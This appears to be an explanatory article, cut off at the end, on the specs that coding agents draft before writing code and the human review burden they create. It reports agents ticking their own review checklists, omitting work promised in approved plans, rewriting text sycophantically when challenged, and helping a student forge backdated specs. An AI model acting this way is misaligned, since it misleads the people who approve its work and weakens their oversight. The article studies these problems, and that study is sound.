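# Review burden and verbosity of requirements and design documents drafted by coding agents

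## What does a coding agent write before it codes, and what does a person approve?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files and runs commands to carry out a software task. Well-known examples are Cursor, Claude Code and OpenHands. A developer types a short request in ordinary language, and the agent plans the change, writes the code, runs it and fixes what fails, often without further help. Since 2025, a group of tools has had the agent first draft requirements, a design and a list of tasks from that request. Most of these tools are designed for a person to approve the drafts before the agent writes any code.

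The drafts exist because a short request leaves most decisions open. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives the example "Add photo sharing to my app." The agent has to choose the file formats, size limit, storage location, compression and permissions, and it usually does so without mentioning it. Piskala's four-sentence version of the request specifies that users can upload JPEG or PNG photos of up to 10 MB, that the photos are stored in Amazon S3 under keys beginning with the user's ID, that only the uploader can delete a photo, and that the app shrinks each photo to at most 1024 pixels. This settles most of the open questions but not who can view the photos, which is fairly important for a sharing feature.

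Those four sentences are a small specification, or spec. A spec is a document, usually written in the plain-text format Markdown, that describes what software should do and guides the agent that builds it. Spec-driven development means writing and approving a spec before an agent writes code. It is usually contrasted with "vibe coding", in which a developer states the intent in a chat and keeps correcting the output. The intent is lost when the chat ends, and colleagues have nothing to review.

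*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that software engineers have argued for writing specifications before code for about five decades, and have complained for as long that the documents take a lot of work to write and go stale. Agents can now take instructions from ordinary prose and also draft that prose in minutes. Nearly all of the 21 practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed supplied the intent, left the drafting to the agent and reviewed the result. A few wrote specs by hand, mainly for their most uncertain work.

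The practice has spread quickly. In July 2026 the same researchers searched public GitHub repositories for files named spec.md or specs.md and found 470,795 files in 73,030 repositories. Of the files, 99.7% date from 2025 or later, and 92% from 2026. One automatic app generator accounts for 13,749 of the repositories, which somewhat inflates the count. The count also leaves out most users of Kiro, because Kiro gives its files other names. A separate search found Kiro's files in 12,910 repositories. Many of the 73,030 projects are probably experiments, since only 923 had 100 or more stars, GitHub's mark of popularity.

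### One request through Kiro

Kiro is Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent. In *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh demonstrate it on an online shop for handmade crafts, with the six-word request "Add a review system for products."

The agent's first file is requirements.md. For this request it held user stories about viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews. A user story is a sentence that names a kind of user, what that user wants and why. Under each story stand acceptance criteria, the stated conditions that the finished software must meet. Kiro writes them in a notation called EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), whose pattern, according to Kiro's *Feature Specs*, is WHEN some event happens THE SYSTEM SHALL respond in some way. An invented pair for the craft shop would look like this:

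> **User story:** As a shopper, I want to rate a craft I bought, so that other shoppers can judge its quality.
>
> **Acceptance criterion:** WHEN a shopper submits a review without a star rating THE SYSTEM SHALL keep the text and ask for a rating.

Both lines add decisions that were not in the six-word request. The story implies that reviewers are buyers, and the criterion makes stars compulsory. A shop owner who disagrees can change either decision at this stage by editing a sentence. Swaminathan and Singh say the file's main benefit is that it makes the assumptions in a prompt explicit, so that the user knows what Kiro is about to build. The user gets this benefit only by reading the file.

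At this point in Amazon's Kiro guide *Requirements-First Workflow*, last updated in June 2026, the user checks that the requirements are complete, reworks the stories and criteria, adds missing scenarios or edge cases, and confirms. Only after the user confirms does the agent write design.md, drawing on the existing code and the approved requirements. For the review system, it produced data-flow diagrams, TypeScript interfaces, database schemas and the addresses other programs would use to reach the reviews. Nearly all of this is implementation detail, which describes how to build the software rather than what it must do. The user then judges the architecture, validates the choice of technology and confirms that the design is feasible. A product manager who could approve the requirements may have no view on a database schema, and Kiro's suggested pattern for product work has the manager review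 the requirements and the engineers validate the design.

The last file, tasks.md, breaks the design into steps, orders them by dependency and links each one to a requirement. For the craft shop, the steps included unit tests, loading indicators, mobile layouts and accessibility work. Swaminathan and Singh attribute these additions to Kiro, but they are also extra scope for the approver to accept or remove. The user reviews the tasks, adjusts priorities, marks some as optional and approves the plan by starting the implementation.

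These pauses are approval gates, where a tool or workflow waits for a person's consent before starting the next stage. Sharma's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)* says of Kiro's standard flow, "You approve each one before the next begins." A user who changes a requirement later edits requirements.md, has the agent regenerate the design and the tasks, and then has two changed files to review again. As of October 2026, Kiro also has a Review button that lets the user attach comments to exact passages and send them to the agent together.

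### The same request through Spec Kit

Spec Kit is a free, open-source tool from GitHub. It installs templates and commands in a project for the user's own coding agent, such as Copilot or Claude Code, to use. According to GitHub's launch post, *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the user supplies a high-level prompt and the agent generates the full spec.

A project begins with a constitution, which is written once. The user types a few principles, and the agent turns them into constitution.md and checks every later step against that file. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* uses the example of a team-planning app whose principles include validating all user input and fully documenting the code. If the craft shop adopted the input-validation principle, it would also apply to the review form without anyone mentioning it again. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025), an early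 comparison of these tools by an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes the constitution as essentially a powerful rules file.

The review system itself would then pass through three commands:

- `/speckit.specify` takes the request. GitHub advises the user to describe what to build and why, and to leave technology out. The agent writes spec.md to a template that calls for user stories, acceptance criteria and functional requirements, among other sections, according to Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit*. An optional `/speckit.clarify` puts questions to the user about anything vague and folds the answers back in.
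- `/speckit.plan` takes the user's choice of technology and architecture. The agent writes plan.md and, as the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) lists them, a research file, a data model and a folder of interface contracts.
- `/speckit.tasks` needs no new input. The agent derives tasks.md from the design files, ordered by dependency.

`/speckit.implement` then starts the agent coding. The spec package, meaning all the files created for one feature before coding, is therefore larger than Kiro's three files. Böckeler counted eight in a trial.

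GitHub expects the user to check each of them. Böckeler quotes its launch post: "Your role isn't just to steer. It's to verify." But the ordinary sequence has no separate step for approving or rejecting the spec or the plan. The user consents by typing the next command, so someone who types all the commands in a row has formally consented to everything.

The one partial exception is the implement command, which looks at the project's checklists before it starts coding and asks whether to continue if any box is empty. GitHub reserves the custom checklists for the reviewer, who should tick an item only when satisfied that the requirement is complete or clear enough. But the specify and clarify commands maintain the built-in requirements checklist, so the agent is checking its own draft there, and a fully ticked list is not evidence that a person has reviewed it.

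Teams that want stricter approval steps can run Spec Kit as an automated workflow, which pauses after the spec and again after the plan for someone to approve or reject the work. GitHub's flow diagram shows that a rejection ends the run. The workflow doesn't pause between the task list and implementation. A project can also use a settings file to replace an approval step with its own version, as a sample in GitHub's reference pages shows.

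### Where the tools require consent

OpenSpec, from the company Fission AI, is the third widely used tool and the most permissive. For each change, the agent writes a proposal, a design, a task list and "change specs" that describe how the software's behaviour will change. When the work is complete, OpenSpec merges the change specs into a lasting spec for each capability. Agarwal and colleagues compared the documentation of five tools and found that the July 2026 version of OpenSpec required no approval at any point. Users can read the files and object, but the agent can continue without their response.

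| Tool | Files the agent drafts before coding | What counts as consent | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | requirements.md, design.md, tasks.md | The user confirms each phase before the next | Quick Spec writes all three without gates |
| Spec Kit | constitution.md once; then spec.md, plan.md with supporting files, tasks.md | The user runs each next command | An automated workflow adds approve/reject gates after spec and plan |
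| OpenSpec | proposal.md, design.md, tasks.md, change specs | None required | The user may review at will |

The other two tools in the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues are stricter about approval than OpenSpec. Conductor, an add-on for Google's Gemini command-line agent, prompts the user to approve the spec, the plan and each phase of the work. MoAI-ADK, built for Claude Code, prompts the user to approve the spec before implementation.

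Almost none of the 21 interviewees used a tool exactly as published. Seven approved each change one phase at a time. Ten approved the spec and then let agents build from it with little supervision, relying on automated tests and on reviewer agents, which are AI agents that check another agent's work. For those ten, most of the human judgement went into that one approval. An approval gate can only make a person click to approve, so whether a tool has one may matter less than the table suggests.

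### One file, two readers

Every file in the package instructs the agent that will write the code and informs the person who must decide whether that code is worth writing. Yanchuleff, a Kiro developer, lists both as benefits in the post *From chat to specs*. The files let the agent start coding without a long, cluttered chat history, and they create "natural pause points where humans can review, modify, and approve the direction." Liberty (2026), in *GitHub Spec Kit*, likewise describes the spec as "readable by both humans and machines."

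The agent and the person approving the text need different information from it. An agent does better with facts it cannot infer from the code. One engineer interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues puts error codes and formal interface definitions into design documents "so that it understands better how the integration goes." The owner of the craft shop wants to know whether non-buyers can leave reviews, and has to find that line among the error codes. Cutting the codes would help the owner but might leave the agent guessing. Agarwal and colleagues observe that the parts of a spec are not equally important: the problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance criteria state intent, and the rest is context for the agent. Kiro and Spec Kit make roughly this division, with behaviour in one file and construction in another, but the user is still expected to go through both.

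That reading matters because, as Agarwal and colleagues warn, when the same agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can pass into all three. If the shop never wanted compulsory stars, the agent will still build the rule and write a test for it, and the test will pass.

Review burden is the time and attention a person needs to check a document properly. It depends only partly on length, since a one-page database schema may take longer to check against existing code than five pages of user stories take to read. Rubber-stamping is approving a document without the scrutiny that could have led to its rejection or correction. A developer who approves a design unread has rubber-stamped it even if the design is sound, but missing a flaw after careful study is not rubber-stamping. An observer cannot easily tell whether a developer scrutinized a document, because confirming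 in Kiro or running the next command in Spec Kit leaves the same trace either way.

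## How long are the drafts, and what fills them?

In September 2025 Böckeler gave Kiro a small bug to fix. Kiro wrote a requirements file with four user stories and a total of 16 acceptance criteria. In one story, a developer wants a function to "handle edge cases gracefully" so that the system stays robust when new category formats are introduced. Böckeler considered the workflow excessive for such a small bug.

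Böckeler gave Spec Kit a larger job, building a pop-up window to summarise data from an existing dashboard. One of her past teams would have rated it at three to five story points, a rough measure software teams use to estimate effort. Spec Kit produced eight files that repeated each other and the existing code, and some already contained new code. The main spec ended in checklists on content quality, completeness and the state of the agent's run. Böckeler found the files "very verbose and tedious to review" and wrote that she would rather review code. She never finished the feature. She thinks she could have built the window with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running Spec Kit and reviewing its output.

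The extra text also misled the agent. During planning, it had written notes on the existing classes (units of code that bundle data with the functions that work on it). When it started coding, it mistook those notes for a specification of new classes and generated them all again, which left duplicates. In a Markdown file, a description of existing code can look almost the same as an instruction to build something. To catch the mistake in advance, a reviewer would have had to notice that the notes could be read either way.

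This is one engineer's experience with a few tasks, and Böckeler warns that the tools may have changed since. She isn't against writing a spec first and often does so herself. The small bug was also an unusual use of Kiro, since the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied commonly skip specs for bugs and small tasks. One Reddit user in their sample advised against spec tools for small changes because the result is "too verbose". By July 2026, Kiro projects on GitHub contained 1,539 files of a separate type for bug fixes, so bugs no longer all have to go into the same requirements file.

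Böckeler's employer, Thoughtworks, has published similar complaints in its Technology Radar, a regular review that rates tools and techniques. *Spec-driven development* (Thoughtworks, 2025) rated the technique "Assess", meaning worth exploring, but noted that some tools generate "lengthy spec files that are hard to review" and that the intended reader of the user stories is sometimes unclear. In April 2026 Thoughtworks gave Spec Kit the same rating, this time drawing on the experience of several of its teams, most of which had used the tool on existing code. One team found that working from spec to plan to tasks revealed problems earlier. But teams also reported "overly verbose markdown outputs that increased cognitive load", and some changed Spec Kit's templates to limit the number of files.

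This is somewhat better evidence than a single trial, though it comes from the same company and includes no measurements. It may also be out of date. The Radar's current edition no longer includes the 2025 entry or the Spec Kit entry, and Thoughtworks warns that it doesn't keep older assessments under review.

### How Agarwal and colleagues measured the specs

Nobody can tell from complaints how long a typical spec is. Agarwal and colleagues measured this in the first systematic study of the practice. They gathered three kinds of evidence largely in parallel, so that each could confirm or contradict the others:

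- **Reddit discussions.** They searched 23 communities with 70 search terms, kept 1,497 posts and comments, and analysed 154 of the highest-ranked. Of these, 99 turned out to be about spec-driven development in practice.
- **Interviews.** They spoke with 21 practitioners between May and September 2026, for a median of 55 minutes. Eight of the 21 had built and released a spec tool of their own. The researchers treated those eight as speaking for what the tools prescribe, and compared them with the 13 who only used such tools.
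- **Repositories.** They started from SpecMine, their corpus of the spec files on GitHub, and added 32,972 requirements files from Kiro. They then kept only projects with a known spec tool, an open-source licence, at least ten stars and at least ten commits that touched a spec. (A commit is a saved set of changes.) They also removed archived projects and copies of other projects. This left 266 repositories with 36,890 specs.

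To find out what the specs contain, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label 1,000 of them. The model was given only the text of each document, without the name of the tool or project, and had to support every label with an exact quotation. A check confirmed that 98.3% of the quotations for the content labels appeared in the documents, so the model invented few of them. But a real quotation can still accompany a wrong label, and the researchers acknowledge that some labels may be wrong.

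The filters removed most of the homework and abandoned experiments that are common in the full corpus. They also raised OpenSpec's share of the sample, to 78.4% of the files. Any figure for specs in general therefore mostly reflects OpenSpec, and the results by tool are more informative.

| Tool and type of spec | Median length in words | Share with a section or more of implementation detail |
|---|---|---|
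| Conductor | 290 | 81% |
| OpenSpec, completed changes | 292 | 40% |
| OpenSpec, changes in progress | 334 | 55% |
| OpenSpec, lasting capability specs | 527 | 75% |
| Kiro, requirements.md | 877 | 75% |
| Spec Kit, spec.md | 1,286 | 88% |
| MoAI-ADK | 1,745 | 95% |

The evidence for two of these rows is weak. Most of the MoAI-ADK files come from the vendor's own repository, so they show how its makers write. The Kiro figure comes from 654 documents in only 13 repositories. The filters excluded nearly all Kiro projects, and the specs in those projects may differ from the ones counted here.

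None of the medians is high. At 500 words to a page, the median Spec Kit spec fills about two and a half pages and the median Kiro requirements file less than two. Many people would call documents of that length short, which seems inconsistent with Böckeler's experience.

### Why the medians understate what a reviewer receives

Much of the discrepancy probably comes from counting one file per package. The Spec Kit median leaves out the plan, its supporting files and the task list. The Kiro median leaves out design.md and tasks.md, and almost every Kiro feature has both. Agarwal and colleagues found 32,972 requirements files on GitHub, 32,123 design files and 31,592 task files, but they didn't report how long the design and task files are. As an illustration, if each were as long as the requirements, a typical Kiro package would come to about 2,600 words. A design with interfaces and database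 schemas could easily be longer than the requirements.

OpenSpec's low figures need a similar correction, because one change can affect several parts of a system and the agent writes a change spec for each part. The corpus contains about 199,000 change specs and 93,307 proposals, which suggests roughly two change specs per change. Most changes also come with a task list and a design, so someone reviewing a change in full would usually read two specs of around 300 words each, the proposal, and those two files.

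The counts also describe the text that projects kept, because Agarwal and colleagues measured each file after its last commit. Developers often revise a draft with the agent before committing it. A 3,000-word draft that a developer cut in half would be counted as 1,500 words. Revision can also add text, so it is unclear whether the counts overstate or understate the length of the original drafts.

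Specs also accumulate. Excluding OpenSpec's change records, the median repository holds 19 specs, and the median spec is 673 words long. Multiplying the two gives about 13,000 words, not counting designs or task lists. Reviewers don't have to approve all of that at once, but they may have to search through it to check whether a new spec contradicts an old one.

### Most specs also say how to build the software

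Length matters less if every line concerns a decision the reviewer can make, but many lines don't. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specs in their sample contain implementation detail, and that in 58.2% the detail takes up a section or more. Among the specs with such detail, 75% name things like classes, functions, file paths or library versions, and 71% describe components, interfaces or data models.

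OpenSpec and Spec Kit both have explicit instructions to keep implementation detail out of the spec, and the tools have other files for it. Yet 88% of Spec Kit's specs have at least one section on it, though each should also have a plan.md to hold it. The same decision can easily appear in both files, as Böckeler found in her trial. The researchers did not compare each spec with its companion files, so the amount of overlap is unknown.

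The definition is fairly broad, counting data models and technology choices as well as code-level detail. If the craft shop's spec said that a review consists of a star rating, a text and an author, the model might have labelled this as a data model, even though the shop owner could easily read it. The 77.6% therefore doesn't measure the share of specs that a non-programmer cannot follow.

Users also include much of this material on purpose. Of the 13 interviewees who used spec tools but did not make them, seven routinely included implementation detail and four included it for some tasks. Six of the eight tool makers kept it out. One user's team adds detail where "AI has very low capability of doing it", and others add facts that the agent could not work out from the code. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that users may have less need to compensate for weak agents as models improve. Facts known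 only to people in the company will still have to be written down somewhere.

### The headings come from the tool

The headings are the clearest sign that some of the text depends little on the task. Agarwal and colleagues divided the sample into 13 document types, such as OpenSpec capability specs and Kiro requirements files. Forty headings appear in most files of at least one type, and 30 of them are that common in only one type. "Functional requirements" appears in 64% to 97% of the files in four types, and in no more than 9% of the files in any of the other nine. A heading tends to be either part of a tool's template or almost absent from that tool's files. If the task determined the sections, similar tasks would produce similar headings in different tools.

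Half of Spec Kit's specs keep the label "(mandatory)" in their headings. The label is meant for whoever fills in the template and is useless in the finished document. This is good evidence that template text passes through to the final version, but weak evidence of readers' inattention, because someone can study a spec closely and ignore a stray label.

Headings also break the text into small pieces. The Kiro requirements files in the sample average about 20 headings each, or roughly one for every 45 words at the median length. This may help a reader looking for a particular rule, but anyone reading from the top has to work out which pieces matter.

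Text under a shared heading can still be specific to the project. "Acceptance criteria" is the most common heading in Conductor's specs, appearing in 87% of them, and it is often the section a reviewer most needs. No one has yet measured how much of a typical spec is reused template text rather than project-specific content. Agarwal and colleagues list this among the questions that other researchers could answer with their corpus.

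### Long specs from short prompts

Public repositories rarely show what a person typed to get a spec. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studies a university course in which students had to record every prompt. Working in pairs, 36 students built applications with coding agents in one week, from 29 September to 6 October 2026. The rules also required a dated spec for each part of the system before its code, and a note in every commit naming the agent that produced it. Students did not always comply, but the researchers could trace the origin of most of the 277 specs.

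Agents committed 191 of the 277 specs, or 69%. Students declared three as handwritten and made no declaration for the other 83. Pinto and colleagues found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write a spec, with a median length of 120 words. The shortest had four words in the original, which they translate as "you can write the spec". Another team used a single 66-word prompt to ask for a spec for every part of its finance application. The project ended up with 52 specs, although later prompts may account for some of them. When a prompt is very short, the agent chooses nearly all the wording, but the student may still have contributed a good deal earlier in the conversation.

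The specs that agents committed had a median of 677 words, compared with 197 for those without a declared origin. These figures don't show that agents write three times as much as people, because many of the undeclared specs are probably placeholders or written by agents. Thirteen specs in one project are eight-word placeholders, and they probably fall in the undeclared group. Four specs in another project have no declaration, but the recorded prompts show that an agent wrote them. In a third project, a student asked the agent for backdated specs at the last minute, and the team's 22 or so undeclared specs probably come from that request. These three projects seem to make up almost half of the undeclared group. Students declared only three specs as their own work, so the course offers no usable comparison between agents and people.

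It does show how much agents can write in a week. The 277 specs total 261,353 words, or about 14,500 per pair, and contain 3,102 acceptance criteria. The assignment's target of 100,000 lines of code excluded documentation, so students gained nothing directly from longer specs. But they had a strong reason to let the agent write the specs, because the deadline was close and every part needed one.

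### Why the drafts get so long

Templates are the best-documented cause of long drafts. When a template has a heading for edge cases, the agent will normally write something under it, whether the request is to build a payment system or fix a misspelled button. Pinto and colleagues saw something similar in an assignment that required every spec to include what to build and why, acceptance criteria, and what is out of scope. Acceptance criteria appeared in 91% of the specs that agents committed, compared with 73% of specs with no declared agent. Because agents reliably fill in the required sections, their specs are more complete but also longer.

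The form of a single sentence can have the same effect. A bug report is often just a statement that a function returns the wrong result. To turn it into a user story, the agent has to add a person who wants the function to work and a reason why. This is probably why the user story for Böckeler's bug included a developer concerned about future category formats.

The effort of writing specs by hand also used to limit their length. An engineer who had to type the acceptance criteria for a small bug would probably have stopped after two or three. An agent can write 16 in about the time it takes to write three, and the person who asked for them hardly notices the difference until it is time to read them. AI companies do charge for the text, in units called tokens, but that charge doesn't include the reviewer's time. One interviewee complained that planning used up 80% of the tokens.

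Model training may add to the length. AI companies train their models partly on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. Longer answers tend to win because they tend to look more thorough, so a model trained on these choices can learn to write more than a task needs. Researchers call this length bias. It is a plausible reason for agents to write overly long specs, but neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Pinto and colleagues tested this.

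The differences between tools suggest that training is not the main cause. OpenSpec works with about 30 coding agents and Spec Kit with about 34, so they must have many agents in common. A general tendency to write too much would lengthen the documents from both tools, but the median Spec Kit spec is more than twice as long as a lasting OpenSpec spec and over four times as long as the record of a completed OpenSpec change. The gap more likely comes from what each tool requires. OpenSpec has the agent describe only what will change, which Thoughtworks (2026) singled out for praise because it suits existing systems. OpenSpec users may also take on smaller tasks, which would produce shorter specs with any tool.

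### Useful detail, repetition, boilerplate and invented context

The text in these files falls roughly into four kinds, and a reviewer has to treat each differently. The table gives invented examples from the craft shop's review system.

| Kind of text | Example | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Useful detail | "Only shoppers who bought a craft can review it." | Decide whether this is right |
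| Repetition | The same rule in the spec, the plan, the data model and the task list | Check that the versions agree |
| Boilerplate | "The review system shall be robust and easy to use." | Recognise it and move on |
| Invented context | "Several sellers have complained about unfair reviews." | Find out whether it is true |

Agents and approvers find different details useful, so a word count can't show how much of a spec is waste. A 1,286-word spec in which every line settles a real question is better than a 290-word one that leaves out who can post a review.

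Some repetition is hard to avoid when a package has several files, because a plan has to refer to the requirements it fulfils. Kiro's task lists keep this short by citing requirement numbers. Copying a rule in full adds more work than just reading the extra words, because the copies can conflict. If the spec lets only buyers post reviews but the data model lets any registered user do so, the reviewer has to compare the two files to find the conflict. Repeating what is already in the code also risks an agent building the same thing twice, as happened to Böckeler.

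Boilerplate is the least harmful kind of filler if the reader can spot it. A leftover "(mandatory)" takes no time to dismiss, and neither do the student specs that consist of a title and "Details will be added here". A sentence about handling edge cases gracefully is more of a nuisance because it looks like a requirement. A careful reviewer will stop to ask which edge cases are meant, and the agent may write extra code to satisfy it. Thoughtworks teams using Spec Kit complained of unnecessary defensive checks, meaning code that guards against unlikely problems. Vague requirements might be one cause, though Thoughtworks doesn't say so.

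Invented context takes the most effort to catch because it reads like information. The reviewer of the craft shop's spec can judge from general knowledge whether only buyers should post reviews, but can't tell from any of the files whether sellers have really complained. If nobody checks, the complaint may be used to justify a moderation feature that was never requested.

In an extreme case from the student course, a student asked for the invention, telling the agent on the last day of the assignment to write specs that would appear to date from the start of the project. The team then replaced the repository's history with one in which 22 commits add specs, three of them dated before the repository existed. Pinto and colleagues discovered the forgery through GitHub's activity log, which still showed the original history of 39 commits and no specs.

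## How much time does reviewing them take?

Böckeler would rather have reviewed code than Spec Kit's documents, but she didn't time either. Eberhardt timed both in a November 2025 blog post for the software consultancy Scott Logic. He maintains KartLog, a small web app that records data from his son's go-kart races. He deleted its feature for managing race circuits, about 1,000 lines of code, and rebuilt it with Spec Kit in two increments. The first changed a circuit from plain text to a record with a name, a position and notes. The second used the device's location to pick the nearest circuit.

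For the first increment he logged the output and his own time at each stage:

| Stage | What the agent wrote | Lines | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Principles for the project | 161 | 5 min |
| Specify | A 189-line spec and a 41-line self-assessment | 230 | 15 min |
| Plan | Five main files | 2,067 | 2 hours |
| Tasks | A list of 66 steps | about 119 | about 40 min |
| Implement | Code | 689 | 30 min |

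The Tasks row is an estimate. Eberhardt's entry for that stage repeats the plan's figures, almost certainly by mistake, because his totals of 2,577 lines of Markdown and 3.5 hours leave only 119 lines and about 40 minutes for Tasks.

Most of the text came from the plan stage. It produced a 500-line quick-start guide, a 444-line description of one code module, a 406-line research document, a 395-line data model and the 285-line plan itself. The finished module was about a quarter as long as its description. The research document justified choosing a component library that every other page of the app already used.

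The second increment produced 2,262 lines of Markdown for about 300 lines of code, and the review took about two hours. That is nearly as much Markdown as the first increment for less than half the code. Much of the review burden therefore seems to come with each run of the process, regardless of the size of the change, which would explain why people complain most strongly about small changes.

Eberhardt usually works without documents. He asks the agent for a piece of work that he can review in about ten minutes, tests the result, and reads the code while the agent starts on the next piece. He got about 1,000 lines of code this way, and spent 15 minutes reviewing it and 9 minutes testing and making small fixes.

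| Work | Lines of Markdown per line of code | Review minutes per 100 lines of code | Multiple of the usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First increment | 3.7 | 30 | 13 |
| First increment, without the plan review | 0.7 | 13 | 5 |
| Second increment | 7.5 | 40 | 17 |
| Both increments | 4.9 | 33 | 14 |
| Both, without the first plan review | 2.8 | 21 | 9 |
| Usual method, including testing | 0 | 2.4 | 1 |

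The table includes a version without the plan review because Eberhardt wasn't sure that users of Spec Kit are meant to read those files, and noted that the two hours "might not have been needed". He gave no breakdown for the second increment. If its plan took the same share of the review time, leaving out both plan reviews would lower the overall multiple to about six. The agent would then build each increment from about 2,000 lines that nobody had read.

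This was one person's first attempt with the tool, on a hobby app, using models from late 2025. He had built the feature before, so he could judge the code quickly and had little to learn from the spec. A developer facing an unfamiliar problem might benefit more from reading the spec.

The baseline review was also very fast. He reviewed 1,000 lines in fifteen minutes, a rate of 4,000 lines an hour, while *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives roughly 100 to 200 lines an hour as the appropriate rate for inspecting program code. At 200 lines an hour, the code review alone would have taken five hours, close to the five and a half he spent reviewing everything with Spec Kit. Part of the fourteenfold gap therefore exists because he knew the code well enough to check it lightly.

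The light check seems to have been enough. He reported no bugs in the implementation from his usual method, but the first Spec Kit increment failed when he launched it because a form never loaded the list of circuits. He pasted the error into the chat and the agent fixed it. The mistake was in the code rather than the spec, so spending more time on the documents probably wouldn't have prevented it.

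### Plan review in a timed experiment

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports review times for more people and a smaller kind of document. Sixteen developers each reviewed two implementation plans for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One plan came from the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, in which the agent studies the code and proposes changes in the chat before making them. The other came from Waypoint, the researchers' own tool, which marks the plan's assumptions and decisions and lets the developer comment on them in place. Participants stopped reviewing a plan when they thought an agent could build from it without help.

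Review and revision took an average of 8.2 minutes in the built-in mode and 18.0 minutes in Waypoint. Times varied widely, with standard deviations of 6.1 and 10.2 minutes, but 14 of the 16 developers took longer with Waypoint. Both averages include time the agent spent revising the plan, so developers spent less time than this reading.

A spec package would probably take longer to review, since these were single plans for tasks the researchers had chosen to fit into one session. Most participants also had five years' experience or less, and none had to use or maintain the resulting software. The averages are better evidence of how long developers choose to spend reviewing a plan than of how long a proper review takes.

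Both conditions had 21 rounds of revision, so extra rounds don't explain the additional ten minutes in Waypoint. Developers made 83 separate requests in Waypoint and 54 in the built-in mode, of which 35 and 13 were about the software's behaviour or about tests and evidence. They made requests of this kind at least as often in the longer reviews, about one every eight minutes in Waypoint compared with one every ten in the built-in mode. Participants' workload ratings didn't differ significantly, so the longer review apparently didn't feel more taxing.

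### When do developers review the same code twice?

Zaninotto (2025), who runs the software company Marmelab, argues in *The Waterfall Strikes Back* that "review time doubles" because technical designs already contain code. By his account, developers have to review that code before the agent implements the design, then review the finished code as well because it will still have bugs. One of his examples is a Spec Kit package of eight files and 1,300 lines for displaying the current date in a time-tracking app.

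A little algebra shows when he is right. Suppose the finished code would take *C* minutes to review if there were no design document. Reviewing the code in the design takes *D* minutes, and having read it saves a share *s* of the later review. The total is then:

*D* + (1 − *s*) × *C*

Review time doubles if the design takes as long to review as the code (*D* = *C*) and reading it doesn't shorten the code review (*s* = 0). Reading the design saves time overall when *D* is smaller than *s* × *C*. For example, if the code would take 30 minutes to review and reading the design first halves that, the developer saves time if the design takes less than 15 minutes to read.

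Review time more than doubled in Eberhardt's first increment. He spent two hours reading the plan files and then 30 minutes on the code. The code alone took 4.4 minutes per 100 lines, compared with 2.4 minutes for reviewing and testing code that had no plan, so reading the plan didn't visibly save time on the code. The comparison isn't exact, because much of the plan was prose and the 30 minutes may include dealing with the bug.

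The saving is probably larger for people who made the design decisions themselves. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a practitioner who had already chosen the problem and the approach, and who finds that code built from "your own specification is a lot less effort to review". A developer who approves an agent's design starts with less understanding of it and has to learn it by reading.

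Developers can also avoid the double review by reviewing only the spec or only the code. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that they should drop the code review, because an agent can regenerate the code at any time, while errors in the spec will reappear in every version. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a case where no person reviewed the code, a change to 189 files in a code base of 717,000 lines. Repeated checks compared the spec with the existing source code until they found nothing new. The agent then wrote the code, and a further audit compared it with the same spec. Zaninotto's objection doesn't apply here, although the repeated checks were a lot of review.

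Other developers make the same trade more informally. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes some who check the plan instead of doing the more laborious code review, assuming the agent will follow the plan. The agent does not always do so. Felder and colleagues had agents build from the approved plans, then checked whether the results fulfilled the developers' own requests. The agents failed to carry out seven of the 18 requests in the built-in mode's plans, mostly promised tests and checks, and two of the 33 in the Waypoint plans. Developers who skip the code review after approving a plan save time but may miss such omissions.

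Zaninotto's argument therefore holds for a careful developer who reads a code-heavy design from an agent and still doesn't trust the implementation. It is weaker for a design that consists of a few decisions in prose, because there is little code in it to review twice.

### The cost moves to planning

The practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied described a similar shift on a larger scale. Most brought up tokens, time or mental effort, and many said they spend more on planning to reduce rework and review later. One interviewee said, "Implementing the actual code is the easiest part right now". Another doubted that any time was saved, because verifying the code still "requires the same number of hours".

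The only figures come from a single Reddit post by a team that compared spec-driven work with direct prompting. The team's spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. The post doesn't separate the time people spent reviewing from the time the agent spent working. This matters because people can do something else while an agent writes, as Eberhardt does with his usual method, but they have to do the reading themselves if it is to serve as a check.

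Some tool makers told Agarwal and colleagues the opposite, that specs made the work less demanding because reviewing a concise spec replaced code review, which one of them called "cognitively expensive". They have an interest in saying so, and nobody timed them. But their account is compatible with the users' complaints, which were about long specs written by agents. Most of the tool makers keep implementation detail out of their specs, which makes *D* small, and they count on skipping most of the code review, which makes *s* large.

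Pressure on code review also makes it attractive to spend time checking documents if that shortens code review later. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* cites telemetry from thousands of developers in which review times rose by up to 91% with AI-assisted work. For a team with a backlog of code reviews, half an hour spent checking a document would be worthwhile if it really saved two hours of code review.

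Besides reading planning documents, reviewers have to check them again each time the agent rewrites them. In *Spec-Driven Development Isn't Waterfall*, Pacheco describes ending up with thousands of lines of specification, mostly generated by the agent. Challenging a doubtful passage often made matters worse, because the agent immediately gave in and rewrote the text around the objection.

### Reading time at three speeds

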